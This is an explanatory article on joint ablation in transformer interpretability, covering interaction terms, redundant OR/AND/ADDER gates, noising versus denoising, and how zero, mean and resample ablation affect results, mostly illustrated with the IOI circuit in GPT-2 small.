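# Ablating groups of neural network components together

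## What it means to ablate network components together

Ablation tests what a part of a neural network does. A researcher disables the part, runs the network again on the same input, and compares the new output with the old one. Joint ablation disables two or more parts at once. Researchers need it because networks often contain several parts that can each perform the same computation, so disabling any one of them changes little. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a trained network's internals to work out how it arrives at its answers.

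### The transformer as a running sum

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which run in parallel and copy information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple neurons that processes each position separately.

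*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these parts connect. Every position in the text has a running sum, the residual stream, which starts as the token's vector. Each attention layer and each MLP takes the current sum as input, computes a vector from it, and adds that vector back. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues showed that an attention layer's output is also a sum, with one term per head. The textbook formula for attention is equivalent but obscures this, because it stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next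 token.

Each head adds its own vector to a sum, so a researcher can replace one head's vector before it enters the sum and run the later layers as usual, without changing the weights. The effects of two such replacements need not add up, because later heads and MLPs apply nonlinear functions to the whole sum. The effect of removing one term therefore depends on which other terms are present. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for this reason, scores for single components need not predict the effect of replacing them together.

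### Components and ways of disabling them

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can disable separately, such as an attention head, an MLP neuron, a whole layer, or an edge, which is the connection between two parts. Ablating an edge changes what a later part receives from an earlier one, without changing what the earlier part contributes to everything else. An ablation can cover all positions in the text or only some. *ObserverBench*, a 2026 paper that tests how well researchers can predict the effects of interventions, replaces head outputs at the final token, whereas Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced them at every position.

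"Ablation", also called "knockout", can refer to any of several ways of replacing a component's output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of reference texts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on some other input. All three remove the information that the component normally supplies about the current input, but the choice of method can change the result.

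Resample ablation is one form of a more general procedure, activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher picks two similar prompts that call for different answers, runs the model on the first, and saves its activations (the values its components compute). The researcher then runs the model on the second prompt, overwrites selected activations with the saved ones, and observes how the output changes. The prompt on which the model shows the behaviour under study is called "clean", and the other is called "corrupted". Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the activations they replace are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore it. Noising and denoising can give quite different results for the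 same component.

### The indirect object task and GPT-2 small

Much of the evidence on joint ablation comes from a single task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". If the second clause begins with "Mary" instead, the correct continuation is "John". The two sentences are a convenient pair for patching because they differ in one word and have opposite answers.

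The usual measure of success is the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John". At a margin of zero, the model gives the two names equal probability, and each additional unit multiplies the odds in favour of the correct name by about 2.7. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this measure to probability or accuracy. It is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally, and it detects damage that weakens the correct answer but leaves it ranked first.

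Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the task to test whether anyone could reverse-engineer a natural behaviour in a real language model. They used GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Across 100,000 sentences, the model's mean margin was 3.56, and it gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The margin depends on the prompts, though. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used the same model and task but started from an intact margin of 2.57, so losing one logit is a larger proportional drop in their study than in the first.

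From their experiments, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit, a subset of the network's components that they took to be responsible for the task. It contains 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, and the S-inhibition heads use that signal to turn attention away from the repeated name. Three name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Two negative name mover heads push the output away from the correct answer, and eight backup heads matter mainly when the name movers are missing. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so the three name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.

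GPT-2 small remains the usual test bed, although it is very old and, at 124 million parameters, very small by 2026 standards. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) and *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) both rely on it and on the IOI task. The model is small enough that a researcher can ablate thousands of different sets of heads. Researchers can also check their results against the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by ablating groups of heads as well as single ones. Vaidvanathan and colleagues regard that circuit as the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. As a result, much of what the field believes about joint ablation is based on one sentence pattern in one model.

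### The one-at-a-time sweep

The usual experiment is a sweep, in which researchers ablate one component, record the change in the margin, and restore the component before moving on to the next. For a model with L layers of H heads, this takes L × H evaluations, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in their review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. GPT-2 small requires 144. The sweep measures how much the output depends on each component when all the others are intact.

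A joint ablation measures how much the output depends on a whole set of components when no member of the set can stand in for another. Early in their work, Wang and colleagues found that they could knock out any one MLP in GPT-2 small, except the one in the first layer, and the model still did the task well. When they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer together, the model could no longer do the task. Someone who saw only the single ablations might have concluded that the later MLPs were irrelevant.

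The gap also appears in larger models, where it can arise simply because many small contributions add up. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that take both images and text, in cases where the picture contradicts what the model learned in training. The researchers ablated a group of 21 heads in one of these models, Qwen-VL 7B. In 85.5% of the examples where this changed the model's answer, no single head could change it alone. In a smaller model, PaliGemma 3B, the share was 35.3%. Yet ablating individual heads still reduced the margin by between 0.2 and 1.7 points. Such reductions can each be too small to change the answer but large enough to change it together, so a researcher who counted only changed answers would miss the effects of single heads.

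Most studies already ablate components jointly, whether or not they describe it that way. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which patches components one at a time to find candidates, from confirmatory patching, which patches many at once to test a proposed circuit. The standard check on a circuit is confirmatory. *CircuitKIT*, a software library for circuit analysis (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), describes this check as ablating every component outside the circuit and seeing whether the behaviour remains. Researchers therefore tend to choose components by their individual effects and then judge the choice by the effect of ablating many components together.

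### What head pruning showed in 2019

The difference between single and joint removal appeared before the IOI work, in research on making transformers smaller. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) took a trained English-to-French translation model and set its heads to zero one at a time. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations. The intact model scored 36.05. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, which processes the source sentence, changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed, and in 4 of those 8 cases the score rose. The largest drop from removing one head was 0.53 points.

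The 96 changes that Michel and colleagues measured by removing single heads sum to a gain of roughly 2.6 points. Most of these changes are probably noise, but their sum would have predicted no harm from removing all the heads together. Yet when they removed 80% of the encoder's self-attention heads, starting with the least important according to a gradient-based score, BLEU fell to around 30. Across the whole network, they could remove up to 20% of the heads in the translation model without a noticeable loss, and up to 40% in BERT, a language model they had tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply.

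In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) attached an adjustable gate to each of the 48 encoder heads of an English-to-Russian model and trained the gates to close where possible. The model lost only 0.15 BLEU with 38 of the heads removed. But they kept training the encoder while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take over the work of the removed ones. The experiment therefore measures how many heads a retrained encoder needs, not how many the original encoder used.

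Kadem and Zheng cite both papers for the claim that most heads can be removed without catastrophic loss. Michel and colleagues found this to be true only when heads are removed one at a time. When they removed heads together, they had to keep most of them. Removing a group of components can therefore have a large effect even if removing each one alone has a small effect.

### Writing the joint effect down

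Two quantities make the comparison exact. The first is the effect of a set. Let S be any set of components. Then

Δ(S) = (clean margin) − (margin with every component in S ablated),

usually averaged over many prompts. A Δ of 1 means that the ablation cost the correct answer one logit of its lead over the wrong one. A negative Δ means that the model did better without the components, as happens with the negative name movers. *ObserverBench* uses the same quantity and refers to the set as an ablation mask.

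The second quantity is the interaction between two components i and j:

I(i,j) = Δ({i,j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j}).

Suppose the clean margin is 3.0. Ablating i alone lowers it to 2.8, ablating j alone lowers it to 2.7, and ablating both lowers it to 0.5. The single effects are 0.2 and 0.3, the joint effect is 2.5, and the interaction is 2.0, so most of the damage appears only when both components are ablated. The interaction also measures how much ablating one component changes the importance of the other. It equals the effect of ablating j when i is already ablated, minus the effect of ablating j in the intact model, which here is 2.3 minus 0.3.

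A positive interaction means that the joint damage exceeds the sum of the single damages, as expected when either component can do the job. An interaction of zero means that the joint damage equals the sum. A negative interaction means that the joint damage is less than the sum, which can happen when one component depends on the other, because disabling one already makes the other useless. Gong and colleagues define the pair interaction with the same sign, as do Vaidvanathan and colleagues, who call it the cross-interaction.

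The definition also applies when i and j are groups of components. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit by patching in activations from sentences with three unrelated names, which lowered the margin by 4.75. Ablating the other 118 heads in the same way lowered it by 1.44. If the two effects were additive, ablating all 144 heads would lower the margin by 6.19. The measured drop was 3.68, less than for the circuit alone, so the interaction is about −2.5. The heads outside the circuit evidently increase the margin when the circuit is intact but shift the output toward the wrong name when it is ablated, so ablating them as well raises the margin by 1.08.

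The joint effect of ablating three components is the sum of their three single effects, their three pair interactions, and a term for any effect that appears only when all three are ablated. Each further component adds a term for every subset that contains it.

Much of the work in joint ablation comes from this growth in the number of possible groups. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and nearly half a million triples, so a researcher must either pick a small group worth testing in full or search for promising sets. The researcher must first decide what to put in place of the missing outputs and how to tell a real interaction from an artefact of that choice. Researchers can detect the importance of some components only after removing a known group. Several different sets may do the same job, and a large ablation can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the task, so the result needs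 controls. Geneticists faced several of these difficulties earlier, when they began to delete genes in pairs.

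## Why single-component tests miss redundant parts

### Two components in three arrangements

A sweep can go wrong even with just two components, A and B. Suppose the clean margin is 3 and ablating both components lowers it to zero, so Δ({A,B}) is 3. The effect of ablating only one of them depends on how they work together.

In an OR arrangement, either component can support the whole margin of 3, so ablating just one changes nothing. In an AND arrangement, the model needs both components, so ablating either one reduces the margin by the full 3. In an additive arrangement, each component contributes its own share, so ablating one reduces the margin by that share, here 1.5.

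| Arrangement | Δ({A}) | Δ({B}) | Δ({A,B}) | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 − 0 − 0 = +3 |
| AND | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 − 3 − 3 = −3 |
| Additive | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 |

The single effects add up to the joint effect only in the additive row. In the AND row they sum to 6, twice the whole margin, so a sweep overstates the components' importance but still finds them. In the OR row a sweep gives two zeros, the same result as for two components that play no part in the task. Testing more prompts would not help, because the zeros are accurate. Removing either component has no effect while the other is intact.

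Redundancy in real models is usually only partial. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but add that a backup tends to restore only part of what the model lost, citing an estimate of about 70%. At that rate, ablating A in the example would cause a drop of 0.9. A sweep would then detect A but measure less than a third of its contribution.

### Three copies defeat a sweep over pairs

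Ablating components in pairs works when there are two copies, but it fails if a third component, C, can also support the whole margin alone. There are then seven ways to ablate some or all of the three components. The three single ablations and the three pair ablations each have an effect of 0, because at least one copy always remains. Only ablating A, B and C together has an effect, which is to reduce the margin by the full 3.

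Every pair interaction is therefore 0 − 0 − 0 = 0. A researcher who measured every pair would conclude that no two of these components interact. The whole effect is in the three-way term, which measures damage that appears only when all three are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that a joint effect breaks down into such terms for a set of any size. With any number of perfect copies, every term is zero except the one for the complete set. If three of GPT-2 small's heads were perfect copies, no single or pair ablation would reveal them, and only one of the 487,344 possible triples would.

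There are theoretical reasons to expect some redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a proof that gradient descent tends towards symmetric solutions when the training data are hierarchical. These solutions spread predictive power over several components, so when a researcher ablates one, the others can compensate.

Direct tests of triples are rarer. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports one on a network trained on data from individual cells. The test ran all seven ablations for each of eight triplets of features (patterns of activation that a separately trained network picks out), with 200 cells per triplet. The paper reports that redundancy deepens from pairs to triplets, but it uses "redundancy" to mean that the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the single effects, as happens when two ablations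 damage the same thing. This is a negative interaction in the notation used here, the opposite of what an OR arrangement produces. An earlier experiment on the same model tested 20 pairs of related features and found none whose joint effect exceeded the sum of the single effects. These results are evidence of overlapping effects, but they do not show hidden copies like those in the example.

### A greedy pass keeps whichever copy comes last

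A greedy pass ablates the components in a fixed order. Unlike a sweep, it restores a component only if ablating it lowers the margin by more than some threshold. Otherwise the component stays ablated for the rest of the pass.

Take the OR arrangement with a threshold of 0.5, and visit A first:

1. Ablate A. The margin stays at 3, a change of 0, so A stays out.
2. Ablate B as well. The margin falls from 3 to 0, a change of 3, so B goes back in.

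The pass ends with the circuit {B}. If it visits B first, it removes B and ends with {A}. With three copies, it removes the first two it visits and keeps the last.

The greedy pass does better than a sweep, which finds neither component. The circuit {B} is faithful, since B alone keeps the margin at 3 with everything else ablated, but it is not complete. A simple test of completeness is to remove the circuit from the intact model and see whether the behaviour breaks. Removing B leaves A in place, and the margin does not change. The greedy pass has found one component that can produce the behaviour, and a researcher could easily mistake it for the only one.

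The same pass keeps both components in the AND arrangement, where ablating either adds 3 to the loss, and in the additive arrangement, where ablating either adds 1.5. At a threshold of 2, though, the pass would remove A and then B in the additive arrangement, because each removal adds 1.5 and the pass compares only the loss added at each step with the threshold.

Researchers have known about the OR problem since the first automated methods. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which applies a greedy pass to a network's edges. In an appendix they built a tiny transformer with one layer and two heads, whose outputs x and y are both 1. Its MLP computes

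1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others alone. The result is 1 if either head is on and 0 if both are off, which makes the MLP an OR gate. They then used zero ablation to see which methods could find both heads. ACDC kept one head and discarded the other. A gradient-based importance score, adapted from the head pruning work of Michel and colleagues, kept neither. Subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the components, kept one head along with several parts that do not belong to the circuit.

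Conmy and colleagues wrote that many easy fixes existed, and they prioritized explaining real language models. They did find that the order of visits mattered in a trained two-layer model. On the induction task, in which a model continues a sequence seen earlier in the text, results were better when ACDC visited each layer's heads in increasing order of index.

Tests on networks with known circuits did little to reveal this problem. Conmy and colleagues also tried ACDC on two transformers that a tool called Tracr had compiled from hand-written programs, and with zero ablation it recovered both circuits perfectly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later examined 129 compiled programs and found essentially no interaction between any component and the rest of the model in 99 of them. An OR gate produces such an interaction, so a method that fails whenever a model contains redundant parts can still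 score perfectly on most of these networks.

### Why a gradient can miss both copies

Gradient-based methods save time by estimating the effects of ablations without performing them. They run the intact model, compute how steeply the output changes with each component's activation, and multiply that slope by the change in activation that an ablation would cause. One backward pass gives an estimate for every component.

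The tiny OR gate shows how this fails. If its output is scaled to give a margin of 3 in the intact model, the margin is 3 × [1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)]. In the intact model x and y are both 1, so the quantity inside the ReLU is −1. Lowering x to 0.9 changes it to −0.9, which the ReLU still turns into zero. The margin does not change, so the slope is 0 and the estimated effect of ablating A is 0. The same calculation gives 0 for B. Adding the two estimates predicts that ablating both would also have no effect, but it actually lowers the margin from 3 to 0.

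This problem doesn't arise with an AND gate, whose margin is 3 × ReLU(x + y − 1). In the intact model, the quantity inside the ReLU is 1, so the slope for each component is 3, and the method correctly estimates an effect of 3 for each.

A greedy pass can do better on the OR gate because it tests B after removing A. The gradient calculation estimates each component's effect with all the others intact, so it never tests B in a state where B matters. More generally, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that for smooth functions, the interaction between a component and the rest of the model depends on second derivatives, or how the slope changes between the clean and corrupted states, which can't be determined from a single slope at the clean state.

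### Noising and denoising find opposite arrangements

All the tests so far are forms of noising, because they start from a clean run and damage it. Denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores clean activations. In the OR example, the margin is 0 when both components carry corrupted activations. Restoring either A or B alone raises it to 3, so denoising finds both. It also finds all three interchangeable copies with one run each, whereas noising detects them only with the triple ablation.

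Denoising fails on the AND arrangement because restoring either A or B does nothing while the other is still corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda show this contrast with the same two gates, and also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's value from the clean run already combines both words, so restoring it makes everything before it unnecessary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives the same rule for components that work in series, where noising finds all of them but denoising finds only the output.

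The definitions in the previous section make the connection exact. Let i be a component and let R be everything else that differs between the clean and the corrupted run. The noising effect of i is Δ({i}). Its denoising effect is the part of the margin that returns when i is clean and R is still corrupted, which equals Δ(i and R together) − Δ(R). Subtracting the first from the second gives

(denoising effect) − (noising effect) = I(i,R).

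For A in the OR example this is 3 − 0 = +3, for the AND example 0 − 3 = −3, and for the additive example 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the equivalent result for transformers, although they write this interaction with the opposite sign. Two runs per component can therefore show that a component has substitutes, however many there are, but not which components they are. The result can also be misleading when a component is redundant with one part of the network and dependent on another, because the positive and negative interactions partly cancel.

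In GPT-2 small, the signs of the interactions fit Wang and colleagues' account of the IOI circuit. With the sign convention used here, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a positive interaction for name mover head 9.9, which backup heads can partly replace, and a negative one for S-inhibition head 8.6, which is useful only if later heads use its output.

The choice between noising and denoising also changes which heads look important. When the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, noising and denoising rank GPT-2 small's heads similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. When the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names, the correlation drops to 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it is only 0.15. Researchers usually run only noising, so they see only one of two rankings that can differ greatly.

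### Gates in a circuit

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended this reasoning from two components to whole circuits in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They treat the edges into a receiver, a part of the network that takes input from several senders, as a gate. In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if every sender is intact. In an OR gate, it keeps its effect as long as one sender is intact. In an ADDER gate, their name for the additive arrangement, ablating each sender removes part of the effect.

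One of the two corollaries they derive is that noising recovers every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but not of the OR gates, while denoising recovers every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but not of the AND gates. Heimersheim and Nanda had already made largely the same point. In the final version of the paper, presented at NeurIPS 2025 with the authors in a different order, Chen, Zhu and colleagues no longer call it a corollary, and they credit the earlier work.

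The other corollary concerns the smallest circuits that pass each test:

- The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains all AND edges, all ADDER edges, and any one edge from each OR gate.
- The smallest circuit with the best possible completeness contains all OR edges, all ADDER edges, and any one edge from each AND gate.

The proof depends on how each gate responds to ablation. Researchers measure faithfulness by ablating everything outside the circuit. An OR gate works at full strength with one edge, so including a second makes the circuit larger without making it more faithful, whereas an AND or ADDER gate loses something with every missing edge. Researchers measure completeness, in the simpler sense, by ablating the circuit itself. An AND gate then stops working as soon as it loses one edge, while an OR gate keeps working until it has lost all of them.

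A method that looks for the smallest faithful circuit will discard redundant edges even when it works perfectly. For example, if two edges feed an OR gate, so that either one is enough, the method will keep only one of them.

Chen and colleagues then compared three families of methods. The first is greedy search, which includes ACDC. The second, which they call linear estimation, consists of gradient-based methods such as edge attribution patching. The third is learned masks. These methods, such as Edge Pruning, give every edge an adjustable weight and train the weights to keep the model's output intact with as few edges as possible. The table gives the share of each gate's edges that each type of method should recover according to their analysis. They also checked this analysis on a tiny transformer modelled on the one Conmy and colleagues built.

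| Method | Direction | AND edges | OR edges | ADDER edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | noising | all | some | all |
| Gradient estimate | noising | all | none | all |
| Learned mask | noising | all | some | all |
| Greedy search | denoising | some | all | all |
| Gradient estimate | denoising | none | all | all |
| Learned mask | denoising | some | all | all |

When an OR gate has two edges, a learned mask keeps only one of them. At least one edge is necessary to reproduce the output, but training penalises every extra edge. The initial values of the mask determine which edge is kept, much as the order in which edges are visited does in a greedy pass.

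Their remedy is to run each method in both directions and combine the results. For ACDC, they add the changes that an edge causes under noising and denoising, then compare the sum with the threshold. This at most doubles the computation, whereas testing every combination of N components would take 2^N ablations. Comparing the two circuits also classifies each edge as AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both.

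### The test on GPT-2 small

These labels come from testing edges one at a time, so they predict the effect of a joint ablation without performing one. Chen and colleagues checked the prediction on GPT-2 small with the IOI task. For each receiver, they removed either one or two randomly chosen edges of the same gate and repeated this 30 times. They measured the change in the output by KL divergence, which captures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. The table shows how much of the receiver's effect on the output remained, along with the interaction calculated from their figures.

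| Gate | Both edges kept | Only the first kept | Only the second kept | Both removed | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.44 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.00 | +0.26 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.00 | +0.03 |

For the OR gate, removing one edge has an effect of 0.01 and removing both has an effect of 0.28, which is 14 times the sum of the single effects. All three signs match the toy example. The labelling nearly guarantees the single-edge results, because an edge is labelled OR partly because it has little effect under noising. The joint result is more informative, because removing two OR edges would also have had little effect if they were unimportant.

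The combined circuits were also more complete. Chen and colleagues removed circuits of the same size from the model and measured how accurately it could still do the IOI task. Lower accuracy means the removed circuit was more complete. With 100-edge circuits from edge attribution patching, accuracy was 0.74 after removing the noising circuit and 0.51 after removing the combined one. With 5,000 edges, it was 0.29 and 0.09. The gap was smaller for ACDC, at 0.26 and 0.21 with 5,000 edges. This is expected because edge attribution patching misses both arms of an OR gate, while ACDC misses only one. However, most of the gain comes from denoising. Removing the 5,000-edge circuit that edge attribution patching found by denoising alone lowered accuracy to 0.13.

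If a method keeps an arbitrary arm of each OR gate, its circuits should differ from run to run. Chen and colleagues produced 30 circuits per method under different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed. Noising circuits differed from one another more than combined circuits did in every case. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits, the average excess was about 90 edges for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for edge attribution patching. Edge attribution patching, the gradient method, is the most consistent of the three because it leaves out the OR edges every time, so consistent results do not show that a circuit is complete. The figures give only the difference between the two kinds of circuit, so they do not show how much of the total variation comes from OR gates and how much from other randomness in the methods.

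Chen and colleagues also matched the gates that ACDC found on the IOI task to the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. Nearly all the OR gates receive their edges from heads with the same role. Several induction heads, which detect repeated patterns, feed the same S-inhibition head, and several S-inhibition heads feed the same backup name mover. AND gates tend to combine different roles. A name mover, for instance, needs input from both an S-inhibition head and an induction head. The edges from the three main name movers to the output form an ADDER gate, so ablating each of those heads alone should detect it. These patterns come from one circuit for one task, but they suggest that heads that appear to do the same thing are good candidates for joint ablation.

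### Limits of the gate account

The proofs assume that each receiver connects directly to the output, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that gates in between make the effects hard to separate. In their example, an AND gate and an OR gate, with two edges each, feed an ADDER gate with two more, and only the ADDER's receiver connects to the output. By the corollary, the smallest complete circuit has five of the six edges, but cutting just the two edges into the ADDER gate would remove the whole effect. In a network with many layers, the corollary therefore does not reliably give the smallest set of edges whose removal breaks the behaviour.

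The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. An ADDER edge should appear in both. If the noising circuit has 100 edges and the denoising circuit only 60, the weaker ADDER edges drop out of the denoising circuit and are labeled AND. If the denoising circuit is larger, the surplus edges are labeled OR. Chen and colleagues compared a 100-edge noising circuit with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges and found the fewest apparent errors when the sizes were about equal, so they used equal sizes throughout. They estimated those errors from the effects of removing edges singly and in pairs. The main test of the labels uses the same kind of measurement, so it is not a fully independent check.

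The measured proportions of each gate type also depend on the method. On the same task in GPT-2 small, ACDC finds AND, OR and ADDER edges in nearly equal numbers, while Edge Pruning finds mostly ADDER edges. The proportions are therefore poor evidence of how much redundancy the model contains.

Some arrangements fit none of the three types. Chen and colleagues mention XOR, a gate that is on when exactly one input is on. Suppose a behaviour requires this gate to be off, and A and B are both on in the intact model. Ablating either one switches the gate on and removes the full margin of 3. Ablating both switches it off again and leaves the margin unchanged. The interaction is 0 − 3 − 3 = −6. Noising would detect both edges, but the single effects would be the same as those for an AND gate.

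On average, the combined circuits are no more faithful than ordinary noising circuits, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show an advantage over existing methods. The exception is edge attribution patching, where noising alone misses both arms of an OR gate and the combined version is clearly more faithful. Their theory predicts no improvement for the other methods, because adding a second OR edge to a circuit that already has one does not make it more faithful. A researcher who checks only faithfulness will therefore not notice that redundant edges are missing.

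The omission matters when the aim is to remove a behaviour. In a small experiment in the final version of the paper, Chen and colleagues looked for the circuit behind a model's responses to a set of harmful questions, then ablated it. Ablating the circuit from edge attribution patching reduced the model's accuracy at reproducing the harmful responses from 92.7% to 29.2%. Ablating the one from Edge Pruning reduced it to 31.4%, and ablating the one from the combined method reduced it to 13.2%.

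## Choosing what replaces the ablated components

In the examples so far, ablating a component meant switching it off. In a real network, the researcher has to replace the component's output with some vector, and the choice of vector can determine whether a joint ablation has any effect.

In the OR gate that Conmy and colleagues built, the two heads both output 1 on every input. Setting both to zero removes the whole margin of 3. Replacing both with their average output, or with their outputs on any other input, removes nothing, because those values are also 1. The results differ because zero ablation tests whether the network depends on the heads' output at all, while mean ablation tests only whether it depends on how that output varies with the input.

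### What each replacement removes

A component's output on an input x is μ + δ(x), where μ is its average over a set of reference inputs and δ(x) is the part specific to x. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to compare zero and mean ablation.

Zero ablation removes both a component's average output and its variation across inputs. It therefore detects components that supply the same vector on every input, which later layers may rely on as a constant. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* treats a large effect of zero ablation as evidence only that the model needs the heads when the alternative is removing them completely. Zeroing a large group removes all of the group's average outputs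 at once, on every input.

Mean ablation removes δ(x) and leaves μ. The reference inputs determine what counts as constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences that used the same templates but three unrelated names, so their averages kept the information that the sentence calls for a name and lost the information about which name. For a group of any size, the total contribution after mean ablation equals the average of the group's total contribution without ablation. However, the average may be a value the network never produces. If a head outputs +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, mean ablation sets its output to 0.

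Resample ablation replaces δ(x) with δ(x′), where x′ is a randomly chosen input called the donor. This keeps μ, removes all information about x, and gives each component a value that it produces naturally. But that value carries specific information about the wrong input, x′. In a large group, many components pass this information to later layers at once.

Patching from a paired prompt takes the replacement values from a prompt that matches x except in the detail under study. This removes that detail and keeps everything the two prompts share, so it usually disturbs a large group less than other replacements do. However, every prompt needs a suitable partner, which may be impossible to construct for broad behaviours. The partner also depends on x, so the patched values can still carry information about x that helps with the task.

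The methods also move a component's output by different distances. If σ is the typical (root-mean-square) length of δ(x), mean ablation shifts the output by about σ. Resampling shifts it by about √2 × σ, because the shift is the difference between two independent deviations. Zero ablation shifts it by √(‖μ‖² + σ²). If the mean output μ has length 3 and σ = 1, these shifts are 1, 1.4 and 3.2. With a paired donor, the shift is σ√(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the two deviations. This is smaller than the mean-ablation shift whenever ρ exceeds one half.

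*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares mean ablation and resampling on 12 blocks of a vision model, using 50,000 images. The ranking of blocks by damage was almost the same under both methods (rank correlation 0.96). Resampling did significantly more damage in seven blocks and significantly less in none, as expected given that it moves activations further from their original values. Using replacement values from a component's natural range therefore does not make an ablation less damaging.

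### How the shifts add up

Suppose a researcher replaces the outputs of k components, and each replacement shifts the residual stream by a vector of length d. The squared length of the total shift is the sum of the k squared lengths plus twice the dot product of every pair:

‖s₁ + … + s_k‖² = kd² + 2 Σ sᵢ·sⱼ, with the sum running over all pairs i < j.

If the shifts point in unrelated directions, their dot products roughly cancel and the total is about d√k. If they all point in the same direction, every dot product is d² and the total is dk. Between these extremes, the total is d√(k + k(k − 1)c), where c is the average cosine between pairs of shifts.

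| Components ablated | Unrelated directions | Average cosine of 0.1 | One direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2d | 2.3d | 4d |
| 100 | 10d | 33d | 100d |

A slight alignment hardly matters for 4 components, but it more than triples the total shift for 100.

Redundant components are likely to be aligned because they write the same information. GPT-2 small's name movers, for example, all write the remaining name. Ablating them removes that information and so produces a large total shift, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. Alignment can also be an artefact of zero ablation, which subtracts each component's average output μ on every input. If those averages share a direction, the disturbance grows in proportion to k, even when the components have nothing to do with the task. Mean ablation avoids this problem.

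Longer shifts can also produce larger interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for smooth functions, the interaction between a component and the rest of the model is at most the length of the component's shift, times the length of the shift in everything that bypasses it, times the greatest curvature of the downstream function between the states involved. When they moved six IOI heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

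The same algebra applies to two ablated components. Switching from mean ablation to resampling lengthens both shifts by a factor of √2, which doubles the product of their lengths. The interaction I(i,j) therefore depends on the type of replacement, so all three effects in its formula have to use the same type.

### Layer normalisation amplifies what remains

Each attention layer and MLP normalises the residual stream before using it. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries and then applies learned weights. The layer normalisation in GPT-2 also subtracts the average entry first. Both methods bring the stream to a standard size, so if an ablation shrinks the stream, normalisation enlarges what remains.

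Suppose the stream is the sum of 100 unrelated vectors of length 1, so its length is 10. Zeroing 4 of them leaves a length of about 9.8, so normalisation makes the others only 2% larger than in the intact run. Zeroing 75 leaves a length of 5 and doubles the others, while zeroing 96 leaves a length of 2 and makes the last four five times as large. Normalisation amplifies components that oppose the correct answer as much as those that support it, so the margin can move either way. When it amplifies supporting components, it hides part of the damage and is therefore one source of self-repair.

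The amplification also varies between inputs. *Centered Ablation* (2026) analyses removing a single direction from the stream, the one that separates the average states of two groups of inputs. The removal makes the two averages equal, but they generally differ again after normalisation, because the model divides each input's state by the length that state has after the removal.

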